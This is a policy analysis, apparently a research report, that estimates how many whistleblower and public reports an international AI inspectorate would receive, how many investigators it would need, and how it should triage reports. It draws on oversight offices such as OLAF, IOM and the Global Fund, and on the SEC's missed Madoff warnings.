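The law follows from counting case-years in two ways, where a "case-year" is one case open for one year. Over *T* years, an office with *L* cases open on average accumulates *L* × *T* case-years. Over the same period, *λ* × *T* cases arrive and each stays open for *W* years on average, for a total of *λ* × *T* × *W* case-years. The two totals are equal except for cases that straddle the start or end of the period, which matter little if the period is long. Dividing both totals by *T* gives the law, *L* = *λ* × *W*.

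An outsider can estimate how many years cases take on average by dividing the number of open cases by the number finished in a year. The estimate works however much individual cases vary, but it assumes that about as many cases finish as arrive.

OLAF's report for 2025 lists 414 ongoing investigations and 209 concluded that year. Dividing the first number by the second gives 1.98 years, or about 24 months. This matches the Supervisory Committee's average duration for non-complementary investigations in 2024, but the match is partly luck because OLAF wasn't in a steady state. It opened 254 investigations in 2025, 45 more than it concluded, and dividing 414 by 254 gives about 20 months.

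The Global Fund had 38 cases open at the end of 2025 and had closed 27 during the year. Dividing the open cases by the number closed per year gives an estimate of about 17 months per case. Six of the closed cases ended in investigation reports. Using 33 months for those six and 14.8 months for the other 21 gives an average of about 19 months (calculated), which is close to the estimate.

The estimate would have been badly wrong two years earlier. At the end of 2023 the Fund had 59 open cases after closing 56 that year, which implies 13 months. The office reports averages of 15.7 and 22.1 months for unpublished cases in earlier years, and the higher one is probably for 2023. When an office works through a backlog, it closes many cases and has fewer left open, and both make the estimate too low.

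We can also use the law to check whether targets are consistent with each other. If the Global Fund kept finishing about 26 cases a year in the same mix and met its targets of 14 and 20 months, it would have about 33 cases open at a time (calculated), which is five away from its current number.

### Who is falling behind?

A backlog grows whenever an office opens more cases than it finishes. The last column in the table is calculated from the offices' counts, assuming for OIOS that each report assigned for investigation became one case. For the International Organization for Migration (IOM), the number of cases opened is also calculated.

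| Office and period | Opened | Finished | Change in open cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOM, September 2023 to August 2024 | 120 | 59 | +61 |
| OLAF, 2025 | 254 | 209 | +45 |
| UNOPS, 2024 | 167 | 144 | +23 |
| World Bank (INT), July 2024 to June 2025 | 65 | 54 | +11 |
| UN (OIOS), outside peace operations, July 2024 to June 2025 | 241 | 235 | +6 |
| Global Fund, 2025 | 25 | 27 | −2 |

A one-year rise in complaints isn't necessarily a problem. UNOPS received 17% more complaints in 2024 than in 2023 (370 against 317, published), and some of its extra open cases will be recent. Growth matters more where the backlog is already large. The UN's population fund, UNFPA (2025), carried over 314 open cases from previous years and opened 134 new ones in 2024. If it closed cases only as fast as it opened them, the old cases alone would take 2.3 years to clear (314 divided by 134, calculated).

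### How the Global Fund cut its open cases from 83 to 38

Open cases at the Global Fund's Office of the Inspector General fell from 83 to 38 in three years. The Inspector General attributes the drop to a more robust intake, a focus on old cases, and investigations led by implementers.

Closing old cases appears to have reduced the open caseload more than turning new ones away, at least after 2023. The office opened 32 cases from 443 reports in 2023 (7.2%, calculated). At that rate it would have opened about 38 in 2024 and 30 in 2025, instead of 26 and 25. That is about 17 fewer new cases, while the open caseload fell by 45 from 83. Even if the office had opened those 17 cases and closed none of them, it would have ended 2025 with 55 open cases. The office may have become stricter about opening cases before 2023, though, in which case these figures understate the effect of turning cases away.

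The office closed 56 cases in 2023 and 27 in 2025, about as many as it now opens. Its open caseload has therefore nearly stopped falling, and it will fall further only if the office opens fewer cases or finishes them faster.

Implementers' own oversight staff lead 18 of the 38 open cases. This shifts a lot of work from the Fund's investigators to the implementers, who may prefer a mild conclusion. The Fund uses the arrangement only where an implementer has shown that it can investigate. Of the other 20 cases, 17 began with allegations and three with the office's own analysis. Only three of those 17 had reached the reporting stage, so most of the work on the Fund's larger cases remains to be done.

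An AI inspectorate could hand minor matters to a laboratory's compliance staff in the same way, but this would be a poor way to shorten the queue when a tip alleges that the laboratory's leaders hid something.

### How reports piled up at IOM

By contrast, IOM's investigators saw their open matters rise from 236 to 617 in the year to August 2023, and then to 1,505 by 31 August 2024, according to IOM's *Report on the Work of the Office of Internal Oversight* (2024).

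| Stage | 31 August 2023 | 31 August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary assessment (intake) | 502 | 1,306 |
| Under investigation | 98 | 159 |
| Under investigation by a third party | 17 | 40 |
| Total open | 617 | 1,505 |

Intake accounted for about 91% of the increase (804 of 888, calculated). The immediate cause was a surge in reports. During the year, 2,803 arrived and only about 2,000 left intake (calculated). Staff closed 1,856 matters after preliminary assessment, up from 1,451 the year before, but arrivals grew faster.

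At that pace, the 1,306 waiting reports were about eight months' work. If staff had taken them in order, a report that arrived on 31 August 2024 would have waited until the following spring for its first assessment. By comparison, the Global Fund completes its whole intake process in 50 days on average. IOM sensibly puts sexual misconduct first, but this makes other reports wait longer. At the end of August, 343 of the waiting reports (26%, calculated) had arrived before 2024.

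None of this shows up in IOM's average for investigations, which it gives as under a year, because a report stuck at intake isn't yet an investigation. Only 16 of its 159 ongoing investigations (10%, published) dated from before 2023. Those figures alone make the office look healthy, but an office can keep its published durations short by letting reports wait before opening investigations.

Investigations may also slow down. IOM finished 59 in the year to August 2024, down from 99, and opened about twice as many as it finished. At 59 a year, it would take 2.7 years to clear its 159 ongoing investigations (calculated). IOM spent significant resources that year on allegations about its Ukraine office, which may explain part of the drop.

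The surge hadn't ended. In *Report on the work of the Office of Internal Oversight*, a set of slides on the same period, the office's director, Eva Bolkart, counted 341 new allegations in September 2024, compared with a monthly average of about 234 in the year before. At that September's rate, the office would receive more than 4,000 reports a year, over twice as many as it had closed.

Screening reports on the day they arrive may help reduce backlogs. Of the 2,803 reports, 1,178 (42%, calculated) were void or outside the office's mandate. Staff can usually recognise such reports quickly, and removing them the same day would leave only reports that need some thought in the queue.

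### Empty posts and idle months

IOM's governing bodies responded to the growing workload by approving 54 posts for the oversight office in 2024, up from 39. Investigator posts rose from 20 to 29 of the total. But 18 of the 54 posts were vacant when the office wrote its report, so only 36 were filled, fewer than the 39 approved a year earlier. Consultants covered some of the vacancies.

A vacancy can create a backlog that lasts long after someone fills it. Suppose an office has ten investigators who each finish ten cases a year, and 98 cases arrive annually. The office can keep up, with capacity for two more. If one investigator leaves, it finishes only 90 cases a year and falls behind by eight. After three years it has 24 extra open cases. Once it hires a replacement, it can again finish only two more cases a year than arrive, so clearing the 24 takes 12 years. An office that expects to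 lose people now and then should have more spare capacity than an ordinary year requires.

Losing one person can also stall a case. The Supervisory Committee examined 52 OLAF investigations that had passed 36 months in 2024, and in 47 of them it found periods of little activity. Most of these breaks lasted three to eight months, but four cases had breaks of 16 to 23 months. OLAF blamed complexity in 85% of the cases. The Committee accepted the breaks as justified in almost 70%, and in the rest it often found that the lead investigator had been away for a long time or that the team had changed.

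Cases also sit idle when investigators juggle too many at once. Suppose an investigator has six cases that each need two months of work. If she does them one after another, they finish after 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 months, an average of seven. If she rotates among all six, nearly all of them finish close to month 12. Some juggling is unavoidable because investigators must wait for banks and national authorities to reply, but once they have enough open cases to fill those waits, each extra one slows the others.

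Attention from managers seems to help cases finish. OLAF must explain to the Committee why any investigation has lasted more than 12 months, and again every six months after that. In 2024 it sent 490 such explanations about 333 investigations. It automatically gives priority to most investigations that pass 36 months. It had closed 44 of the 52 by the end of the year, most of them before month 42. Some were probably close to finishing anyway. But if priority at 36 months gets cases finished, OLAF could try giving priority at 24 months.

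The Committee also found that 16% of OLAF's lengthy cases in 2024 had passed 36 months, up from 10% in 2019, which it thought was consistent with falling staff numbers and more complex investigations. But fewer staff don't always mean slower cases. The Global Fund's Inspector General had filled 52 of 63 budgeted posts at the end of 2025, counting auditors as well as investigators, and had paused outside recruitment until a reorganisation in 2026. Its unpublished cases still finished about a month faster than the year before.

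OIOS made its gains during the UN's hiring restrictions, with most of its newly approved investigator posts still empty. It attributes the gains to changes in its structure and processes. It also passes about half of the reports from outside peace operations to other bodies, so other offices handle part of the workload, and the time they take isn't counted in the 11.4 months.

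## How many reports would an international AI inspectorate have to handle?

An inspectorate that accepted reports only from people who work for AI developers might receive a few dozen to a few hundred a year. If it accepted reports from anyone, it might receive 3,500 to 5,000 a year. Both estimates are rough because they are based on company hotlines and offices that deal with other subjects.

No international AI inspectorate appears to exist yet. The nearest thing is probably the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act but has no powers under any wider treaty. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations that assess its models from inside the company, under protocols that include discussions with employees. OpenAI agreed to their presence, whereas an inspectorate would need access that a company couldn't withdraw.

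### If only laboratory staff can report

One way to estimate the number is to multiply the number of staff at AI developers by the rate at which employees elsewhere make reports. The data company Zeki counted 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten AI companies in August 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). The median organisation in NAVEX's hotline data received 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025, a record. At that rate, the 20,900 people would send about 345 reports a year.

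The rate varies enormously between organisations, and it also depends on which channels they track.

| NAVEX figure for 2025 | Reports per 100 employees | Reports a year from 20,900 people (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the middle 80% of organisations | 0.3 | 63 |
| Median, web forms and hotlines only | 1.06 | 222 |
| Median, all organisations | 1.65 | 345 |
| Median, organisations that track every channel | 2.36 | 493 |
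| High end of the middle 80% | 13.6 | 2,842 |

The second row is the closest match to an inspectorate, which wouldn't hear about conversations between employees and their managers.

The headcount is less of a problem than the rate. Zeki relied on public information, so it may have missed people, and it left out managers, executives and non-technical staff. But counting whole workforces at the three best-known developers gives a similar answer. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). OpenAI had about 4,500 in March and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* (2026). Google DeepMind had 5,600 in September 2025, according to Woo's *Google DeepMind* (2025).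 Together that makes 15,400 to 18,900 people, who would send 254 to 312 reports a year at the median rate (calculated).

The true number would probably be lower than 345. About 48% of the reports in NAVEX's published data for 2025 concern workplace conduct, such as incivility, harassment and discrimination. Without them, the 345 would fall to about 180. NAVEX also leaves out organisations that received fewer than ten reports in the year. A company with 500 employees and the median rate would have received about eight, so small companies with few reports are missing from the data, and the median is probably too high for companies of that size.

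The biggest difference is that NAVEX's reports go to the employer. Writing to an international inspectorate is a much larger step, and an employee whose manager fixes the problem has no need to take it. The EU's experience with other large technology companies suggests that few people report to an outside regulator. The Commission received 20 whistleblower reports in 2024 under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, according to the certification company AI CERTs, a secondary source. It says the Commission's older antitrust channels have received about 100 messages a year since 2017. The platforms employ far more people than the AI developers' research teams do, so if these figures are even roughly right, a staff-only channel could receive tens of reports a year rather than hundreds.

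Staff counts can also lead to an underestimate of how many reports will arrive, because they usually leave out some people who could know about a breach. Epoch AI's figures for AI companies, for example, aim to count full-time, permanent employees and not part-time data contractors. Staff counts also exclude former employees, who may feel freer to talk and are numerous because researchers so often move between rival laboratories. Of the people who left DeepMind's technical teams in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to Zeki's figures. An inspectorate should therefore expect some reports about a developer to come from people who now work for a competitor. These reports may be accurate, but the inspectorate's staff would want to know about the new job.

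The workforce is also growing. Zeki found that research and engineering hiring across the sector has grown by 23% a year since 2022. If headcount grew at that pace for three more years and employees stayed as likely to report as they are now, 345 reports a year would become about 640 (calculated).

### If anyone can report

Public channels show how many reports could arrive if the inspectorate accepted them from anyone. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about how EU institutions treat people, handled 3,490 in 2025 (European Ombudsman, 2026). The integrity unit of the Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in developing countries, received only 49 cases in 2024, according to the fund's *Investigative activities*.

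| Office | Reports received | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Green Climate Fund | 49 | 2024 |
| Global Fund | 416 | 2025 |
| UN (OIOS), all reports | 1,847 | 2024 |
| European Ombudsman | 3,490 | 2025 |
| World Bank (INT) | 4,268 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| European Public Prosecutor's Office, private parties only | 4,629 | 2025 |
| OLAF | 4,961 | 2025 |

The two climate and health funds show that an open channel doesn't attract thousands of reports if few people know about it. An international AI inspectorate would be in the news from the day governments founded it, and a large share of the public uses the products of the companies it would inspect. The number of reports it received would probably be closer to the numbers for the offices at the bottom of the table.

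Those totals can also change quickly. The Ombudsman's complaints rose by 54% in a year (from 2,264 to 3,490, published). The office thinks part of the rise came from AI tools that suggest the Ombudsman to people looking for help with the EU administration. The same could easily happen to an AI inspectorate. A chatbot might give people who want to complain about AI the inspectorate's address and a well-written draft of the complaint.

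An open channel would therefore receive 3,490 to 4,961 reports (calculated), roughly ten to 14 times the 345 estimated for staff. If staff sent only 100, the open channel would receive 35 to 50 times as many. Most of the gap comes from the difference in size between the two groups. A few tens of thousands of people work on frontier models, while many millions could be annoyed by a wrong answer, a cancelled subscription or a job lost to automation. Few of these complaints would concern an international agreement, just as the World Bank's investigators can't act on most of the complaints they receive.

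Neither estimate includes accusations by one government against another. These would be few, but each could take more work than a hundred letters from the public.

### Have existing AI channels published any counts?

Counts from AI reporting channels would be better than any of these comparisons, but none seem to be available yet for the two official channels most like an inspectorate's.

The EU's AI Office opened its whistleblower tool at the end of November 2025 (Pingen 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The tool is for people with a professional connection to AI providers, including employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies, who can stay anonymous. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains how to use it but doesn't give the number of reports. AI CERTs found no published statistics as of early 2026, and no date is known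 for their release.

Even when a count appears, the first year's figure may be unusually low. EU law did not automatically protect people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act until 2 August 2026, as eucrim noted, so an employee who knew about a breach in the spring had good reason to wait until August. To qualify for protection, a person needs only "reasonable grounds to believe" that the information was true, according to AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI.

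The AI Office separates insiders from everyone else. People who don't qualify for the whistleblower tool can use a complaints tool, but they must give their name and contact details, according to the European Commission. Companies that build products on other firms' general-purpose models have a third channel, which isn't anonymous either. This seems a sensible design for an inspectorate to copy. Requiring a name probably discourages some frivolous complaints from the public, while insiders, who have more to lose, can still remain anonymous. Separate channels would also give planners separate counts for the two groups, which they now lack.

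California's frontier AI law, SB 53, created another official channel. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public, and must publish a summary every year. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, which in August 2026 listed none as filed.

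That summary may not show how many employees came forward, because it will contain anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, according to the text of the law on CounselStack. Developers must also report their own incidents, and these required filings are very different from an engineer's secret report. Nobody can get the missing details through a public records request, because the law exempts both incident reports and employees' reports.

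Nonprofits such as AIWI are another possible source of data, but the number of people they help would be a poor substitute for a count of reports. Some people who ask for advice may decide not to report, and others who have a good lawyer may report without contacting a nonprofit.

### How much work would 1,000 reports bring?

Because the number of reports is so uncertain, the table assumes 1,000 a year, and its results can be scaled up or down. All of them are calculated from four opening rates at other offices. The number of investigations open at once comes from Little's law, assuming that investigations last one to two years.

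| Opening rate | Investigations a year | Open at once | Investigators, low estimate | Investigators, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (World Bank) | 15 | 15–30 | 3 | 6 |
| 6% (Global Fund) | 60 | 60–120 | 10 | 24 |
| 22% (OLAF) | 220 | 220–440 | 37 | 88 |
| 37% (UN peace operations) | 370 | 370–740 | 62 | 148 |

OLAF's 22% is a share of completed assessments, so the third row applies to an inspectorate that has already removed irrelevant letters. For 1,000 unscreened reports, the second row is closer to OLAF's experience.

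If an inspectorate receives 1,000 reports a year and intake takes 60 days, which is the Global Fund's target, about 164 reports will be in intake at any time (1,000 × 60 ÷ 365). Having that many open doesn't mean staff have fallen behind.

The staffing estimates use OIOS planning figures from *Internal oversight* (2025), the UN Independent Audit Advisory Committee's review of the office's budget. OIOS assumes that an investigator has five investigations open on average and completes six a year. By Little's law, the average case therefore takes ten months. The low estimate uses the OIOS figure of six completions a year. The high estimate also assumes five open cases per investigator, but has each case lasting two years, so an investigator finishes only two and a half a year. Both estimates are rounded up to whole people.

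The high estimate may be too high if cases last two years only because investigators are waiting for replies, since each investigator could then handle more than five. But the International Organization for Migration's results suggest that two and a half cases a year is plausible. Its office finished two to three investigations per approved investigator post in the year to August 2024 (59 investigations for 20 to 29 posts, calculated), although some posts were vacant and new reports were piling up.

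An inspectorate would need more posts than investigators, because some posts are always empty. OIOS plans for a vacancy rate of 10%. At that rate, an inspectorate would need 27 posts to have 24 investigators at work, and 165 posts to have 148 (calculated). OIOS's regular budget for 2026 provides $7.9 million and 33 posts for investigations, or about $240,000 a post (calculated). At that price, 27 posts would cost about $6.5 million a year and 165 would cost about $40 million.

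An inspectorate that hires only enough people for its first year could be short of staff by its third. Complaints to OIOS, for example, had almost tripled in a few years. It expected 131 investigations under its regular budget in 2026 but had the staff to complete only 96, and calculated that it would need seven or eight more investigators.

These figures don't include a separate intake team. For example, if each report takes an average of one working day to assess and a person works 220 days a year, assessing 1,000 reports a year would take about five people. Many reports would take ten minutes, but a plausible technical allegation could take a week.

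### Opening the channel mostly adds intake work

Reports from the public are much less likely than reports from staff to lead to an investigation, so most of the extra work of an open channel is in reading them. An open channel therefore doesn't need ten times as many investigators as a staff-only one.

Suppose laboratory staff send the inspectorate 345 reports and it investigates 22% of them. If it also accepts reports from the public, it receives 4,000 in total and opens cases on 1.5% to 4.5% of those from the public. The lower figure is the World Bank's rate, and the higher is the European Public Prosecutor's Office's rate for reports from private parties in 2025.

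| Who can report | Reports a year | Investigations a year | Waiting during a 60-day intake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff only | 345 | 76 | 57 |
| Staff and the public | 4,000 | 131–240 | 658 |

In this example, reports grow almost twelvefold, but investigations grow only about two- or threefold. At one day per report, the intake team would grow from about two people to 18. The 22% for staff is a guess, since no office publishes the share of AI insiders' reports that lead to an investigation. If the true share were lower, opening the channel would increase investigations by a larger factor, but it would still add far more reading than investigating.

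A stronger argument against mixing the two groups in one queue is that, at 4,000 reports a year, staff reports would make up less than a tenth of what the intake team reads. A tired reader who has just set aside 30 complaints about chatbots might well skim the next message, which could be from an engineer.

### Where the comparison may fail

The offices behind these rates mostly investigate fraud and staff misconduct across thousands of projects and workplaces. An AI inspectorate would deal with a small number of companies and sites, so its reports would probably arrive much less evenly. At NAVEX's median rate, a developer with 2,000 technical staff would produce about 33 reports a year. If a tenth of those staff wrote in about the same training run, 200 reports could arrive within days. They might lead to a single investigation, and the number of investigations opened per report would then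 fall for the year even though every report was accurate. An inspectorate would need people it could move to intake at short notice, and software that groups reports about the same event.

Having few companies to watch would also help, because investigators could learn how each developer stores its records and whom to ask for them. A World Bank investigator may need to learn this again for an unfamiliar contractor each time.

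That advantage could disappear if the evidence is hard to understand. An investigator can check a forged certificate by phoning the hospital named on it, but checking whether a developer trained a model beyond an agreed limit requires examining computing logs that the developer controls and may have altered. Laboratories are competing to hire the people who can do this, with salaries that Nolan compares to those of professional athletes. A post that costs $240,000 a year, including overheads, is unlikely to attract many of them. The inspectorate might have to borrow specialists or train its own, and in the meantime its cases would probably take closer to two years than one. I therefore trust the high staffing estimates more than the low ones.

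Secrecy laws could reduce both the number of reports and their usefulness. In California, officials who pass on reports must strongly consider risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. CalMatters (2025) explained that state legislators may receive reports with parts blacked out because a company called them trade secrets. A foreign inspectorate could hardly expect to see more than they do. If national authorities became its main source, it might receive many reports with the facts it needed to check already removed. Employees on government projects may also be breaking the law simply by writing to an international body.

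Fear of being identified matters most for the reports an inspectorate would most want. If six people know about a hidden training run, NAVEX's median rate implies that the six would send about one report every ten years, on any subject (6 × 1.65% is about 0.1 a year). This estimate is too low, because people who witness something serious are presumably much more likely to report than the average employee. Even so, an inspectorate could receive 4,000 reports a year without hearing from any of the six.

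Finally, serious breaches of an AI agreement may be much rarer than fraud. Development banks finance so many contracts that some are bound to be corrupt every year, while only a few companies can train a frontier model. Suppose five breaches happen in a year and each leads to four reports. Then 20 of 1,000 reports (2%) would concern a real breach. At the UN's rate for peace operations, an inspectorate would investigate 370 of the reports and find no breach in at least 350 of them. At the World Bank's rate, it would open only 15 investigations, which could cover all five breaches only if its staff picked the right reports.

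## Which reports should such an inspectorate examine first?

An inspectorate should start with the reports where a check would prevent the most expected harm for the effort required. These will usually be severe allegations that include a detail staff can easily check, preferably with someone other than the developer. Such checks can be worth making even if most of them find nothing.

### When is a report worth checking?

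A report is worth checking when

*p* × *H* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability that the report is true, *H* is the harm that acting on a true report would prevent, and *C* is the cost of checking. If a check costs $0.5 million and acting on a true report would prevent $100 million of harm, the check is worthwhile when the report has more than a 0.5% chance of being true (0.5 ÷ 100).

This is why a low base rate, meaning that few such reports are true, doesn't justify ignoring them. Fifty checks cost $25 million. If 2% of the reports are true, those checks uncover one breach on average, which averts $100 million of harm. The checks are therefore worth making even though 98% of them find nothing.

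The $0.5 million is an assumption, but some real investigations cost about that much. GAO's figures for the Integrity Committee, the US body that examines inspectors general, imply around $0.3 million in planned spending per completed investigation (calculated). Inspecting a data centre would probably cost more.

The harm is much harder to estimate. It includes only what the inspectorate could still prevent, so it shrinks once a developer has trained a forbidden model and copied it. If acting would prevent $10 million in harm instead of $100 million, the threshold rises to 5%, and a report with a 2% chance of being true no longer justifies a $0.5 million check. The threshold also doubles if the check catches only half of real breaches.

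An inspectorate with limited staff can't check every report that passes, so it should rank them by expected harm averted per dollar, as in this invented example.

| Allegation | Chance it is true | Harm averted if true | Cost of check | Expected harm averted | Per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hid a failed safety test | 40% | $10 million | $0.2 million | $4 million | $20 |
| Developer hid a training run | 5% | $100 million | $0.5 million | $5 million | $10 |
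| Someone stole a trained model | 10% | $200 million | $4 million | $20 million | $5 |
| Developer filed a form late | 90% | $0.2 million | $0.05 million | $0.18 million | $3.60 |

An inspectorate would not make the best use of a small budget by ranking reports on likelihood alone, which would put the report of the late form first, or on severity alone, which would put the report of the stolen model first.

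The ranking can go wrong when one check would use most of the budget. With $4.2 million, an inspectorate working down the list would make the first two checks, skip the third because it couldn't afford it, and check the late form instead. Those three checks would avert about $9.2 million in expected harm, while checking the stolen model and the failed safety test would avert $24 million on the same budget. If investigators are scarcer than money, the table should list their working days instead of dollars for each check.

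### How much should a specific detail count?

Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports are true, a base rate of 5%. Suppose also that half of the true reports and a tenth of the false ones name a particular training run. Then 25 true reports and 95 false ones name a run, so a report that names one has a 21% chance of being true (25 of 120).

The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. The detail is five times as common in true reports as in false ones, so the odds become 5 to 19, which is again 21%.

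The other 25 true reports are among the 880 that don't name a run, so each of those 880 has a 2.8% chance of being true. That is still well above the 0.5% threshold in the first example, so inspectors should move a severe allegation down the list if a detail is missing, but not remove it.

For AI, useful details might include a named training run, a date, a site, or a log that someone can check. Nobody has measured how much weight these details deserve, so the factor of five is only an illustration. The weights can be multiplied together only if the details are independent. A second independent detail with the same weight would raise the chance from 21% to 57%, but someone who knows a run's name will often know its date too, so the second detail would often add less.

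People can also invent details, and chatbots make this easier. If 40% of false reports named a plausible training run, that detail would be only 1.25 times as common in true reports, and it would raise the chance that a report is true from 5% to 6%. A log that staff can check should keep more of its value as evidence, because someone who invents an entry usually can't make the real log match.

### The complaints about Bernard Madoff

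Bernard Madoff confessed in December 2008 to running a Ponzi scheme, in which he paid clients with other clients' money while claiming to invest it. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee said in the committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010) that Madoff stole at least $50 billion. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, had been receiving warnings since 1992. Its inspector general counted six substantive complaints in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009).

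| Date | Source | Specific content |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Complaint about an associate's investment company | It offered "100%" safe investments; the SEC learned that Madoff handled all the money and claimed years without a loss |
| 2000, 2001 and 2005 | Harry Markopolos, an investment analyst | About 30 warning signs in the 2005 version, which called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely" |
| 2003 | A hedge fund manager | Nobody could reproduce Madoff's returns, which had shown no link to the stock market for over ten years |
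| 2004 | Emails the SEC found at another firm | A step-by-step argument that Madoff couldn't be making the options trades he claimed |
| 2005 | An anonymous informant | Suspected a massive scheme and had withdrawn over $5 million |
| 2006 and 2008 | A "concerned citizen" | Madoff had mixed a client's assets with the firm's; the 2008 version added that he kept a second set of records on a computer he carried |

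The SEC followed up on these complaints with two investigations and three examinations related to Madoff's investment business, so its opening rate would have looked good. But its staff never verified his trading with an independent third party.

They came close several times. In 1992 they looked at Depository Trust Company (DTC) records, but got them from Madoff instead of from DTC, which holds securities for brokers. Later, examiners drafted a letter asking an industry regulator for trading data, but didn't send it because reviewing the data would take too long. A financial institution told another examination team's manager that Madoff's account showed no transactions for the period in question, and the manager didn't follow up.

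Comparing Madoff's account statements with DTC's records would have exposed his fraud. In January 2005, a statement for a fund that invested through Madoff showed $2.5 billion of shares in large US companies, according to Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff*. DTC's records showed that Madoff held less than $18 million of those shares. The ABA Journal reported that Madoff expected the SEC to call DTC and end the fraud.

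Suppose such a check had cost $100,000 and exposing a fraud would have saved investors just $1 billion. The check would have been worthwhile if the chance of fraud was above one in 10,000.

Kotz blamed inexperienced staff, poor planning and a narrow focus on other offences, such as trading ahead of customers' orders. Staff caught Madoff in contradictions but accepted his explanations. Two offices examined him at the same time without knowing it until Madoff told one about the other. According to Time, a branch chief took an "instant dislike" to Markopolos and declined to take a thick file he offered. Kotz found no evidence that financial or personal ties to Madoff had influenced the work, so a new inspectorate could easily make the same mistakes even with honest staff.

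The failed checks also did harm, because Madoff told hesitant potential investors that the SEC had already examined him. An AI developer could use a superficial inspection in the same way, so an inspectorate that closes a case without finding a breach should state exactly what it tested.

Kotz started from a known fraud, so his findings don't show how many equally detailed complaints the SEC received about honest firms. Without that number, we can't judge how much weight to give the detail in a complaint. Checking with a third party makes sense either way, because the same check could have quickly cleared an honest firm.

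The changes Kotz was considering included requiring that someone experienced in the subject review a tip before the SEC decides not to act on it, and that staff record who made each decision and why. He also wanted examiners to verify a sample of trades with third parties whenever someone made a specific allegation of fraud. For AI, the third party might be the cloud company that rented out the computers. A developer that owns its data centres is harder to check this way, although its electricity supplier could still confirm whether a site was drawing unusual amounts of power.

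### How should the inspectorate organise its queue?

The simplest design is a single queue in which staff take reports in order of arrival. This treats everyone alike and gives people no reason to exaggerate, but it can be slow. If the queue grew to eight months, as it did at the UN's migration agency in 2024, a warning about a three-month training run would be useless by the time anyone read it.

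A fast lane for severe claims solves that problem as long as few reports enter it. An inspectorate that receives 4,000 reports a year gets about 77 a week. If 5% go into the fast lane, staff have about four urgent reports each week. Once people learn that the word "catastrophic" gets a quick reading, a third of reports might include it, and staff would have about 26. Staff should choose the lane themselves, based on what the report alleges and whether they could check it. Even a well-run fast lane makes everyone else wait longer, and an important report that sounds dull may end up in the slow lane.

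A cheap first check before a full inspection lets the inspectorate find many more breaches on a limited budget. Suppose five of 100 reports of hidden training runs are true. A full inspection costs $0.5 million and always finds a breach if there is one. A first check costs $10,000, flags 90% of the true reports and wrongly flags 10% of the false ones.

| Approach | Total cost | Breaches found on average |
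|---|---|---|
| Fully inspect all 100 | $50 million | 5 |
| First check, then inspect the 14 flagged | $8 million | 4.5 |
| Fully inspect 16 chosen at random | $8 million | 0.8 |

For the same $8 million, the first check finds over five times as many breaches as inspecting reports at random, but it misses one true report in ten. If each breach found averts $100 million of harm, an inspectorate with unlimited money and staff should inspect all 100 reports, since the extra $42 million averts another $50 million. A first check can also alert a guilty developer, who may then hide the evidence, which is another reason to start with records that someone else holds.

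None of these designs measures how many true reports staff have wrongly set aside. Doing so requires re-examining a random sample of all the reports they set aside. Suppose a second reader examines 150 of 3,000 such reports and decides that three deserved a check. The best estimate is then that 60 of the 3,000 did (2%), with a 95% confidence range of about 12 to 170. At a day per report, the second reading would take one person less than a working year.

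Staff should mix these reports with new ones so that the second reader doesn't know what the first one decided. But both readers can miss the same thing, and a report that the second reader thinks deserves a check may still be false. Some of the sample should therefore go on to the cheap first check, whatever the second reader thinks.

A random sample can also miss serious breaches because they are rare. If only four of the 3,000 reports concerned real breaches, a random sample of 150 would have just a 19% chance of including any of them. If all four were among 300 severe allegations, a random sample of 100 of those would have an 80% chance of including at least one. An inspectorate should therefore re-examine a larger share of severe allegations than of minor ones, and adjust for the unequal sampling when it estimates the total.

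### False accusations and planted reports

The threshold rule so far ignores the harm that an inspection does to a developer that has done nothing wrong. Its engineers lose time, its customers may leave, and the people under suspicion may suffer for months. If *F* is that harm, a check is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > *C* + (1 − *p*) × *F*

If each false accusation does $2 million of harm, and the earlier figures of $100 million and $0.5 million still apply, the threshold rises from 0.5% to about 2.5%. A 2% chance then no longer justifies a full inspection, but it can still justify a quiet look at records, which costs less and harms the accused much less. Inspectors should put off visible steps, such as a site visit, until a first check has raised the probability.

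Rivals might also plant reports, because an inspection that delays one developer helps its competitors. These reports could be unusually convincing, since laboratories hire each other's staff and a competitor may well know the names, dates and sites of real training runs. An inspectorate that inspected whenever a report contained enough details would be easy to manipulate.

Keeping inspections confidential would reduce what a rival gains, though the developer's engineers would still lose time. Inspectors could also visit every developer at random times, so that a visit wouldn't imply an accusation. Punishing people who knowingly lie might deter some planted reports, but it is hard when a report is anonymous, and it could frighten honest employees who aren't sure of their facts.

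The SEC pays rewards for useful tips and can permanently bar people who make three or more frivolous claims for a reward. It barred five people in the year to September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). An inspectorate may not have this power, which in any case does little to deter people who aren't seeking a reward.

### What happens when machines write the reports?

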